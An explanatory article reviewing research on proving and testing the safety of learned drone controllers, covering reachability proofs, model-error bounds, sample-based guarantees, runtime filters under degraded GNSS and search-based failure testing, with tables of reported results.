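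3. **Keep the difficult cells.** Changes that help at step 30 can spoil the proof for step 12. The software therefore stores every cell whose box came close to the hazard set, together with the step at which this happened, and includes it in all later training.
4. **Verify the result.** The stages don't guarantee a proof for every step, so the verifier checks the finished controller over the whole horizon and records the cells that it proves safe.
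5. **Train further controllers for the rest.** The software groups the unproved cells by the obstacle or limit involved and retrains a copy of the controller for each group. It repeats this until every cell has a controller with a proof.

Before take-off, the drone looks up which cell it is in and uses that cell's controller throughout the flight. This makes the task easier, because one network may pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right. Wu and colleagues' algorithm labels unproved cells "unsafe", although these cells may be safe. The fifth step could never finish if the starting region contained an unavoidable unsafe state, because no amount of retraining would produce a proof for it.

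### Fifty steps, or one second

Wu and colleagues proved the whole starting region safe for 50 steps, using four controllers for fixed obstacles and two for moving ones. They compared their method with six others that train controllers for safety but don't aim for a proof. For each task, the table gives the best of these six, meaning the one for which the verifier could prove the whole region safe for the most steps. It also gives two further results for fixed obstacles and includes a three-dimensional quadrotor with twelve variables, for which the target was 15 steps.

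| Task | Training method | Steps proved for the whole region | Share of region proved for the target horizon | Share safe in 500-step tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, fixed obstacles | Wu and colleagues | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 2D, fixed obstacles | RESPO | 14 | 60.4% | 99.9% |
| 2D, fixed obstacles | MBPPO | 9 | 58.9% | 84.5% |
| 2D, fixed obstacles | CAP | 3 | 0% | 99.5% |
| 2D, moving obstacles | Wu and colleagues | 50 | 100% | 100% |
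| 2D, moving obstacles | CAP | 8 | 57.1% | 99.2% |
| 3D, fixed obstacles | Wu and colleagues | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| 3D, fixed obstacles | CAP | 4 | 0% | 59.2% |

The tests used 10 million random starting states. With fixed obstacles, the CAP controller passed the tests from 99.5% of the starting region, yet the verifier could not prove any of the region safe for 50 steps. Nearly all of the region must therefore be safe, but the computed boxes had grown too wide for the verifier to prove it.

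At 0.02 seconds a step, 50 steps are one second of flight and 15 steps are 0.3 seconds. A proof that covers one second can miss many later failures. The MBPPO controller was safe from more than 99.9% of the region for 50 steps, but from only 84.5% for 500. The controllers of Wu and colleagues had no failures in 500 steps, but only tests support this for the last nine of those ten seconds. Wu and colleagues name this as the main weakness compared with a proof that holds for unlimited time.

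The short horizon also makes the moving obstacles less demanding, because they move only 1 to 3 centimetres in the one second that is verified. Each obstacle takes 500 steps to cover its whole path, and the longest path is 32 centimetres. The moving obstacles are also smaller than most of the fixed ones, which may be why two controllers were enough.

The proofs reduced the drones' performance only slightly. With fixed obstacles, the average reward was 401, compared with 411 for the best other method, a difference well within the variation between flights. For a car that had to keep to its lane, however, the reward was only 214, compared with 383 for the best other method.

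### Training time and the value of extra controllers

Fifty steps form a very deep network that the penalty calculation has to go back through, so Wu and colleagues split the horizon into segments. The verifier computes a box for the end of one segment and starts the next from that box, so the training software only has to go back through the last segment. The table shows the time for 20 rounds of training on one cell of the two-dimensional drone's starting region, using a 12-core processor and one graphics card.

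| Horizon | With segments (seconds) | Without segments (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| 10 steps | 13.7 | 35.8 |
| 15 steps | 15.9 | 86.8 |
| 20 steps | 19.6 | 152.1 |

For the three-dimensional drone, the time without segments rose from 31 seconds at five steps to 404 seconds at eight, but with segments it rose only to 50 seconds. Wu and colleagues don't report the total time for training or for the final proofs. These totals can't be calculated from the figures for one cell, because they also don't report the number of cells or training rounds.

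Starting again from a box makes the later boxes wider, but Wu and colleagues can accept this because training keeps the boxes small. Each segment also covers several steps, because training on one step at a time might produce a controller that keeps the drone safe at step k but flies it straight at an obstacle a few centimetres away.

In two dimensions, the extra controllers mattered less than the training. A single controller could be proved safe for 50 steps from 97.6% of the region when the obstacles were fixed, and from 96.9% when they moved. For the three-dimensional drone, a single controller reached only 74.7%, even though the proof covered far fewer steps.

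### What model error does to the proof

All these proofs concern the neural model of the drone's motion. Wu and colleagues give no limit on how far its predictions differ from the equations, let alone from a real drone. A small difference could invalidate the guarantee. If the model's acceleration were wrong by a constant 0.2 m/s², or 2% of gravity, an uncorrected drone would be 10 centimetres off after one second, which is the distance from the edge of the starting region to the nearest fixed obstacle. A real controller would correct some of this error, but the proof doesn't show how much.

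A verifier can allow for model error if there is a limit on it. Suppose each prediction is wrong by at most D, and one step of the closed loop multiplies the distance between two states by at most L. After k steps, the real drone can differ from the model by at most

D · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

With D set to 1 millimetre, and treating the state as a single distance, the limits are as follows.

| L | After 15 steps | After 50 steps |
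|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.1 cm | 1.8 cm |
| 1.00 | 1.5 cm | 5.0 cm |
| 1.05 | 2.2 cm | 20.9 cm |

A controller that makes nearby flight paths converge therefore tolerates much more model error than one that lets them drift apart. Training for small reachable sets should favour controllers that make paths converge, although Wu and colleagues did not measure whether it does.

In the three-dimensional task, the published coordinates extend the starting region to x = 0.5, exactly where one of the obstacles begins, and the two overlap in the other directions. A drone that starts at this edge and moves towards the obstacle at 0.05 m/s will be inside it one step later, whatever the controller does. Yet the reported proof covers the whole starting region. The experiment may have used slightly different coordinates, or the drone's motion under the neural model may differ from its motion under the equations.

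### Safe starting states for a learned model

An earlier study, *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, did include a limit on the model error. Gupta and Hwang (2020) trained one network on 1,000 recorded transitions to predict a drone's motion and a second to fly the drone past two cylindrical obstacles. They measured the motion model's errors on separate data and allowed for errors of up to three standard deviations in each variable.

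The reachable set from the starting region touched one of the obstacles, so the controller failed the check. Gupta and Hwang then worked backwards to find out which starting states were still safe. They used a function l(s) that is zero or negative inside an obstacle and positive outside it, and defined for every state s

V(s) = the lowest value of l along the flight from s, with the model errors that bring the drone closest to an obstacle

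A state with V(s) ≤ 0 may lead to a collision. Removing these states from the starting region leaves a set from which the drone can fly safely, even though the controller failed verification over the full region. In a comparison with sampled flights, this set was somewhat smaller than the true safe set.

The drone was very simple. Its state consisted of three position coordinates, and the controller chose its speed and direction directly. Gupta and Hwang computed V by solving a differential equation numerically. The time this takes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and they say the software has handled up to ten variables.

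Errors can also exceed the limit of three standard deviations. If the errors were normally distributed, about one in 370 would exceed it in each variable, and errors may be larger in states that the recorded data didn't include.

A more accurate model didn't necessarily lead to a safer controller. For a ground robot with two variables, Gupta and Hwang trained motion models on 300, 600 and 1,000 samples, then trained three controllers on each model. The standard deviation of the error in x fell from 0.00114 to 0.00031, but the safe share of the starting region showed no consistent trend. All nine controllers failed the check, and one trained on the most accurate model had no safe starting states.

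### 896 variables and a linear controller

In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) verified controllers for a helicopter model with 896 variables rather than ten. Verification over 1,000 steps took an average of 2,963 seconds, or about 49 minutes.

The controllers they verified were not neural networks. A *linear controller* multiplies the state s by a fixed table of numbers K, and the helicopter model was linear as well. One step of the closed loop is then

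s′ = T · s + w

where the matrix T combines the motion with the controller, and w is a disturbance with known limits. Two steps give T · T · s plus disturbances, so 1,000 steps still amount to a single matrix acting on the starting state. For 896 variables, multiplying two such matrices takes about 719 million multiplications, which a modern processor can do in a fraction of a second. A grid with only two pieces per variable would have 2⁸⁹⁶ cells, a number with 270 digits.

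A neural network rules out this shortcut because each hidden unit has two cases, as in the ACAS Xu networks. The motion model of Wu and colleagues has 12 hidden units, so 50 steps involve 600 units and up to 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations of cases, not counting the controller's units. A drone with six variables and a neural network can therefore be harder to verify than a helicopter model with hundreds of variables and a linear controller. The helicopter model is also easier to verify because its motion is linear, whereas a real drone's motion involves the sines and cosines of its tilt even with a linear controller.

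The number of variables affected the runtime, but far less than it would on a grid. Xiong and Jagannathan built the larger models by stacking copies of a 28-variable helicopter model.

| Copies | Variables | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 2.1 seconds |
| 8 | 224 | 70 seconds |
| 16 | 448 | 458 seconds |
| 32 | 896 | 2,963 seconds |
| 64 | 1,792 | no result within an hour |

From 224 variables upwards, each doubling made the computation take about 6.5 times as long, until it reached the time limit. The ten runs with 896 variables varied widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 2,907 seconds. At least one must have taken more than an hour, because the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 1,450 seconds if all ten had finished within that time. Much of the variation comes from the search for suitable controllers. The software generates ten linear controllers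 at random and looks for a safe sequence of them, in which the controller can change every 100 steps. If it finds none, it generates ten new controllers.

The copies also don't affect one another. Xiong and Jagannathan acknowledge that they could have verified each copy separately. At 2.1 seconds each, all 32 would have taken little more than a minute. They stacked the copies to test how the method scales.

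In their system, a neural network flies the drone, and the linear controllers take over when the network's next command might take the drone out of the verified states. On a six-variable model of a drone in changing wind, finding and verifying the linear controllers took an average of 1.5 seconds. During training, an unprotected network broke the safety limits 864,467 times, while a protected one never did. Xiong and Jagannathan trained no networks for the models with 448 and 896 variables, because reinforcement learning was unlikely to find a reasonable controller for them within an hour.

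### A small controller for a large planner

Networks that plan a drone's path can have millions of parameters, far too many for a verifier. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) leaves the planner unverified and uses it only to propose a path. A small network with two hidden layers of eight units then keeps the drone on that path. Its inputs are the differences between the drone's state and the next few points of the path.

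During verification, the path is a fixed list of numbers, so the size of the planner does not matter. The verifier unrolls the flight into one large calculation and bounds every state the drone can reach from a small box of starting states under limited disturbances. If these bounds avoid the obstacle and end in the goal region, the path goes into a library. In flight, the planner proposes a new path, and the drone follows the most similar one in the library.

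The method worked on quadcopter models with six and twelve variables. Each model had to pass an obstacle during a five-second flight of 100 steps.

| Motion model | Variables | Pieces of the starting box | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 6 | 4 | 123 seconds |
| Neural network | 6 | 25 | 60 seconds |
| Equations | 12 | 4 | 2,153 seconds |

The twelve-variable proof took about 36 minutes, 17 times as long as the six-variable proof with the same number of pieces. It covers a much longer flight than the 0.3 seconds that Wu and colleagues verified, but only for starting states in a small box around the beginning of one path. To cover a larger region, Nath and colleagues divide it into cells and verify a separate path for each. Once they have computed the reachable sets, checking them against a new arrangement of obstacles takes 0.12 seconds. The result in the second row of the table has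 the same weakness as the proofs by Wu and colleagues, because it applies to a neural model of the motion.

For one type of planner, 78.5% of 126 proposed paths were safe when the six-variable drone flew them without correction, and 94.4% were safe with the small controller. With the library, 100% of the paths flown were safe, because the drone discards any path that has no proof.

Nath and colleagues also show that tests can easily miss a rare failure. In one million simulated flights along another path, the six-variable drone hit the obstacle seven times. At that rate, a test of 100,000 flights would have an even chance of finding no collisions. The computed reachable set overlapped the obstacle, which warned of a possible collision, and the simulations confirmed that the danger was real.

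### How a learned safety filter failed

Nath and colleagues compared their method with a *neural control barrier function*, a learned filter that changes a controller's commands when they appear dangerous. Its network gives every state a score, which should be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter works only if every state with a score of zero or more has at least one command that keeps the score from becoming negative.

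Training usually enforces this condition only at sampled states. Between the samples, the score may be positive even when no command can keep the vehicle safe, so the filter intervenes too late or in the wrong way. In 1,000 simulated runs of a wheeled robot with such a filter, the robot stayed safe in only 46.4%. This failure rate can't be applied to quadcopters, but a quadcopter filter trained this way would also have gaps between the sampled states. The small tracking controller, in contrast, had a proof that covered the whole starting box.

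## Drone racing: guarantees from sampled flights

A verifier that can't enclose every possible flight can simulate a random sample and calculate how rare failures must be. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues did this in *From Global to Local* (2026) for a learned controller that flies a drone in a race against another drone to a gate. The twelve state variables are each drone's position and velocity in three directions. The model leaves out tilt and rotors, and each drone can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² in every direction. A conventional controller flies the opponent aggressively towards the gate.

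### Overtaking outside the downwash

The hazard set includes the air that the opponent's rotors push downwards. To stay out of it, the drone must satisfy

(horizontal distance)² > 0.2 · (1 + h)

where h is how many metres the drone is below the opponent, or zero if it is level or higher. At the same height, it must stay 45 centimetres away horizontally. One metre lower, the distance is 63 centimetres, and four metres lower it is 1 metre. The 45 centimetres also apply above the opponent at any height, so passing directly overhead counts as a violation even with 10 metres to spare.

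The drone must also stay inside a funnel that narrows towards the gate. One metre before the gate, it may be up to 1.05 metres off the centre line, sideways or vertically, and this limit shrinks to 5 centimetres at the gate.

The drone's target is to be ahead of the opponent, flying faster, and within 30 centimetres of the centre line in both directions. A state passes only if the drone reaches this target from it within a fixed number of steps and without a violation. A state therefore also fails if the drone only follows the opponent at a safe distance.

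*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, the classical way to find the passing states, computes the best achievable outcome at every point of a grid. Even with ten points per variable, the table for this race would take up 4 terabytes at four bytes per value. The ACAS Xu studies needed fewer variables because they used only the intruder's position relative to the drone. This race requires both drones' positions because the gate is fixed in space.

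### A learned score for every state

Smith and colleagues use a neural network instead of a grid. They define a function r that is positive when the drone has reached its target, and a function c that is positive while it violates nothing. A flight's score is

the highest value, over all steps t, of min(r at step t, lowest c up to step t)

Suppose r is −0.6, −0.1 and 0.3 over three steps, and c is 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. At the third step, the smaller of 0.3 and 0.2 is 0.2, so the flight succeeds with a score of 0.2. If c had fallen to −0.1 at the second step, the score could not have risen above −0.1 afterwards. (The researchers also shrink later values by a constant factor, which doesn't change the sign.)

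The *value* of a state is the best score that any controller could achieve from it. Reinforcement learning estimates this value and learns a policy alongside it. The states with a positive estimate form a proposed safe set. The estimate may be too high, so the set needs checking.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a controller fails from more than 10% of the starting states. A random flight then succeeds with a probability below 0.9, and 66 independent flights all succeed with a probability below 0.9⁶⁶, which is about 0.001. If 66 random flights produce no failure, the tester can therefore claim a failure rate of at most 10% with 99.9% confidence. For a failure rate e and a confidence of 1 − b, the number of flights is

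N ≥ ln(1/b) / ln(1/(1 − e))

*A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (2022) derives this formula for any measured score as well as for pass-or-fail results. If the smallest clearance in 66 flights is 60 centimetres, we can again be 99.9% confident that at least 90% of all flights keep at least that much clearance.

Smith and colleagues use a looser bound:

N ≥ (2/e) · (ln(1/b) + d)

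d is the number of quantities that the samples determine, such as one safety margin or one radius. With e = 0.1, b = 0.001 and d = 1, the result is 158. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022), which inspired part of their method, uses the same bound with d = 1 to set the learned score above which a state counts as safe.

| Allowed failure rate e | Allowed error b | Flights, first formula | Flights, looser bound |
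|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 66 | 158 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 688 | 1,582 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 6,905 | 15,816 |
| 0.1% | 1 in a million | 13,809 | 29,631 |

Raising the confidence from one error in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of flights the first formula requires, whereas a tenfold lower failure rate takes ten times as many. By the same formula, 158 flights without a failure would support a failure rate of 4.3% instead of 10%.

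The first formula doesn't include the number of state variables, and d in the second counts only the quantities determined from the samples. A drone with twelve state variables therefore needs no more flights than one with two, although each flight may take longer to simulate. But a guarantee from sampled flights is much weaker than a proof, and the share of the state space proved safe is still zero.

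The guarantee holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled from, and the failures may lie close together. In twelve dimensions, a box that spans 56% of the range of every variable has only 0.1% of the volume, and a box that spans 83% has 10%. A controller could therefore fail everywhere in the middle of the state space, where most flights take place, and still have a failure rate of 10% over uniformly sampled states.

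### One margin for the whole region

The first of the two checks takes place before the race:

1. The software picks 158 random states and pairs each with a second state close by. It simulates both flights with the same commands, namely those that the learned policy gives from the first state. For every time step, it records the greatest distance between the two flights of any pair.
2. To check a state, it simulates one flight with the learned policy. It converts the recorded distances into safety margins and subtracts these from r and c at every step. If the flight's score is still at least zero, the state belongs to the *global set*.

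For example, if two drones start 5 centimetres apart, differ in speed by 5 centimetres per second and receive the same commands, they can be 15 centimetres apart after two seconds. A flight that clears the downwash by 10 centimetres would therefore not count as safe.

Smith and colleagues' theorem puts a 10% limit on the share of all sampled pairs for which the check passes although safe overtaking is impossible. This is weaker than their conclusion that each state in the global set has a failure probability of at most 10%. If the global set took up 20% of the sampled region, half of the set could be wrong without breaking the theorem's limit.

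The figure of 158 pairs is also based on a single margin, but each time step has its own. For a 20-step flight (d = 20), the same bound would require 538 pairs.

### Growing the safe set during the race

The global check rejects many safe states, because one margin has to suit the whole region. If the drone is outside the global set during the race, the software finds the nearest point on the set's boundary and draws a ball around it. It simulates 158 flights with the learned policy from random states in the ball. If any fail, it shrinks the ball until the nearest failure is outside, and samples again. When a batch produces no failures, the ball becomes the *local set*.

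The procedure stops after a maximum number of rounds and returns the last ball even if it was still finding failures. In that case, no batch without failures supports the final radius, and the earlier samples provide little evidence about it. Halving the radius of a twelve-dimensional ball leaves 1/4,096 of the volume, so 158 samples from the large ball would probably all miss the small one.

Testing the final ball with new flights would help, because it would give an estimate of the ball's error even if a few of those flights failed. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) distinguishes a set's true error, which nobody can observe, from an estimate of it, the share of test samples that fall outside the set.

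The local check may use more flights than the simulated race needs. The motion model contains no randomness and includes the opponent's controller, so a single flight from the exact current state would show whether the learned policy succeeds from there. The other flights become useful when the drone measures its state imperfectly.

The result of the checks determines which controller flies:

- **Already in the target set:** a planning controller tries to keep the drone ahead and take it through the gate.
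- **In the global or local set:** the learned policy flies.
- **In neither:** a planning controller tries to return to the nearest verified set.

The planner simulates many random variations of a series of commands and favours those that score best. In recovery, it starts from the commands the learned policy suggests. Smith and colleagues state that this mode has no safety guarantee and that a way back may not exist.

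The guarantee for the learned policy ends when the drone reaches the target set, so it doesn't cover the final approach to the gate. It also assumes that the learned policy flies all the way to the target. If a later check fails and the planner takes over, the drone no longer follows the flight that the software checked.

### 500 races

Smith and colleagues compared their method with seven others in simulation, using 500 random starting states from a limited region. They counted a race as a success if the drone reached the gate safely and before the opponent.

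Three of the competing methods were designed for safety. One was the planner with penalties for violations. The other two were the planner and a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, each with a filter that changes dangerous commands. The remaining four were parts or variations of the new method: the learned policy alone, the planner without safety rules, the planner starting from the learned policy's commands, and the full switching system with the planner in place of the learned policy.

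The full method had the highest success rate in both comparisons. The researchers publish the rates only as a bar chart, and each rate combines safety with winning, so the chart doesn't distinguish unsafe flights from slow ones. In the simulated races they describe, the safety-oriented rivals tended to head for the gate at the expense of safety. Used alone, the learned policy did worse, partly because it had learned to reach the target set but not to stay there.

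With 500 races, a measured success rate near 50% is accurate to within about 4 percentage points. Smith and colleagues plan to test the method on real drones.

### Correcting the command or the input

A check at every step can also take much less computation than 158 simulated flights. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) tests two filters that make such checks on delivery drones that keep apart by changing speed. Each simulated episode has about 65 drones on crossing and merging routes. Once a second, a learned policy slows each drone, holds its speed or accelerates it, in steps of about 2.6 m/s. The hazard is two drones coming within 100 metres horizontally, which Zongo and Wei call a near mid-air collision.

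The policy trained on accurate positions, but satellite signals in cities can be blocked, reflected or faked. In the tests, an adversary shifts the reported positions and speeds to hide danger. The degradation level R ranges from 0 to 1, and R = 1 allows errors of 60 metres along each axis and 2 m/s in speed.

Both filters first calculate the most dangerous traffic situation that fits the reported data, using a short formula for each nearby drone. At an assumed level of 0.7, the calculation moves each of two drones up to 42 metres towards the other along each axis, or 84 metres combined.

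The *action filter* then checks the policy's command. It gives each pair of drones the score

h = distance² − 100² + α · distance · (rate at which the distance grows)

and allows only commands that keep h at 80% or more of its present value one second later. Suppose a drone is 200 metres behind a slower one and approaching at 10 m/s, with α = 5 seconds. Its score is 40,000 − 10,000 − 10,000 = 20,000, so the next score must be at least 16,000. Holding speed gives 16,600, which passes. Accelerating gives about 13,350, so the filter blocks it and substitutes the nearest allowed command.

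The *observation filter* gives the policy the worst-case positions and speeds as if they were the real ones, and does not change the command that the policy outputs.

The action filter brought no measurable improvement. At moderate settings it rarely intervened. When it assumed the maximum degradation, it overrode nearly every command at low values of R without improving safety. With α = 20 seconds, the drones did worse than without a filter. Zongo and Wei's explanation is that the filter looks one second ahead, so its overrides disrupt a policy that has learned to resolve conflicts over many seconds.

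The observation filter worked much better. The table shows near mid-air collisions per episode, with an assumed level of 0.7 and 100 episodes for each setting.

| Degradation R | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Averaged over all the levels tested, the rate fell from 0.24 to 0.02, and the average minimum separation rose from 250 to 375 metres. With perfect signals, however, near collisions rose from 2 to 8 in 100 episodes. Counts this small can differ by chance, but Zongo and Wei attribute the rise to corrections for errors that weren't there. The rise also occurred when the filter assumed a level of 1. The filter hardly helps if the assumed level is too low. When it assumed a level of 0.1, near collisions stayed frequent once the true level reached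 0.25.

Neither filter needs retraining or special hardware, and Zongo and Wei consider the computing time negligible compared with the one-second step. The filters may make flights longer, since drones that react to worst-case positions slow down earlier and more often, but Zongo and Wei have not yet measured this.

They point out that an action filter can come with a formal guarantee, whereas the observation filter relies entirely on the policy. However, their action filter doesn't fully enforce the conditions for that guarantee. It assumes that the other drone will hold its speed for the next second, although that drone may be accelerating, and it picks the least bad command when none is allowed. The evidence for the observation filter is purely statistical. Even 100 episodes without a near collision would only show, with 99.9% confidence, that near collisions occur in at most 6.7% of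 episodes.

### Searching for failures

Random flights are an inefficient way to find rare failures, so *search-based testing* uses earlier results to choose the next test. A common form is *fuzzing*, which makes small random changes to earlier inputs. The definition of failure depends on the task. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) uses "crash" for both a walking robot's fall and a car hitting a pedestrian.

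*DiCriTest* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) applied a search of this kind to five learned controllers, including the ACAS Xu networks. For ACAS Xu, the search starts with 2,000 random encounters and divides the possible starting conditions into subspaces. While the failure rate over the last 1,000 tests is above one in 1,000, it makes small changes to encounters whose outcomes depend strongly on such changes. When the rate drops below that, it moves to untested subspaces, often near those with many failures.

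In 100,000 tests, DiCriTest found 172% more failures than random testing and 22% more than MDPFuzz, an earlier fuzzing tool. Random testing covered the most subspaces (303, compared with 135 for DiCriTest and 98 for MDPFuzz) but found the fewest failures. Chu and colleagues also count a test as a failure if the system exceeds the permitted number of attempts, so the total may include tests without a collision.

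A search can't replace the random sample in the formulas above. It picks starting states that look dangerous, so its failure rate can't be used to estimate how often ordinary flights fail.

Both approaches depend on how long a simulated flight takes. *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025) reports times for a drone with a fault previously found in systems based on PX4, a conventional autopilot. One flight that reached the fault took over 24 seconds in full simulation, but less than half a second in a *surrogate*, a simplified model that keeps only the behaviour relevant to the fault. If run one after another at these speeds, the flights counted in this section would take the following times.

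| Purpose | Flights | At 24 seconds each | At 0.5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of the local check in the race | 158 | 63 minutes | 79 seconds |
| Failure rate of 0.1%, error of one in a million | 13,809 | 3.8 days | 1.9 hours |
| A search with 100,000 tests | 100,000 | 28 days | 14 hours |

Even the surrogate would be far too slow for checks during a race. Such checks are feasible only with a very simple motion model or many simulations running in parallel.

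Recent search tools use the surrogate to choose tests and the full simulator to confirm them. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) places obstacles in a drone's way and predicts how closely the drone will pass them. It lists the tests with the smallest predicted clearance, swaps some for more varied ones, and flies only the final list in the detailed simulator. *DreamTest* (2026) trains its surrogate on the motion of the system under test. On tasks that include parking a car, it confirmed a first failure after a median of 1.5 to 12.5 simulator runs, depending on the task and the search method. The surrogates take time to train, but the tester can reuse them.

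A learned model can also generate the tests. In *Revealing Safety-Critical Scenarios for UTM via Transformer*, Tang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce difficult scenarios for software that manages many drones from the cloud. Such software can often recover from faults by itself, so its critical failures are rare and hard to find by chance. In a 700-hour simulation study, the network found weaknesses eight times as efficiently as tests guided by experts.
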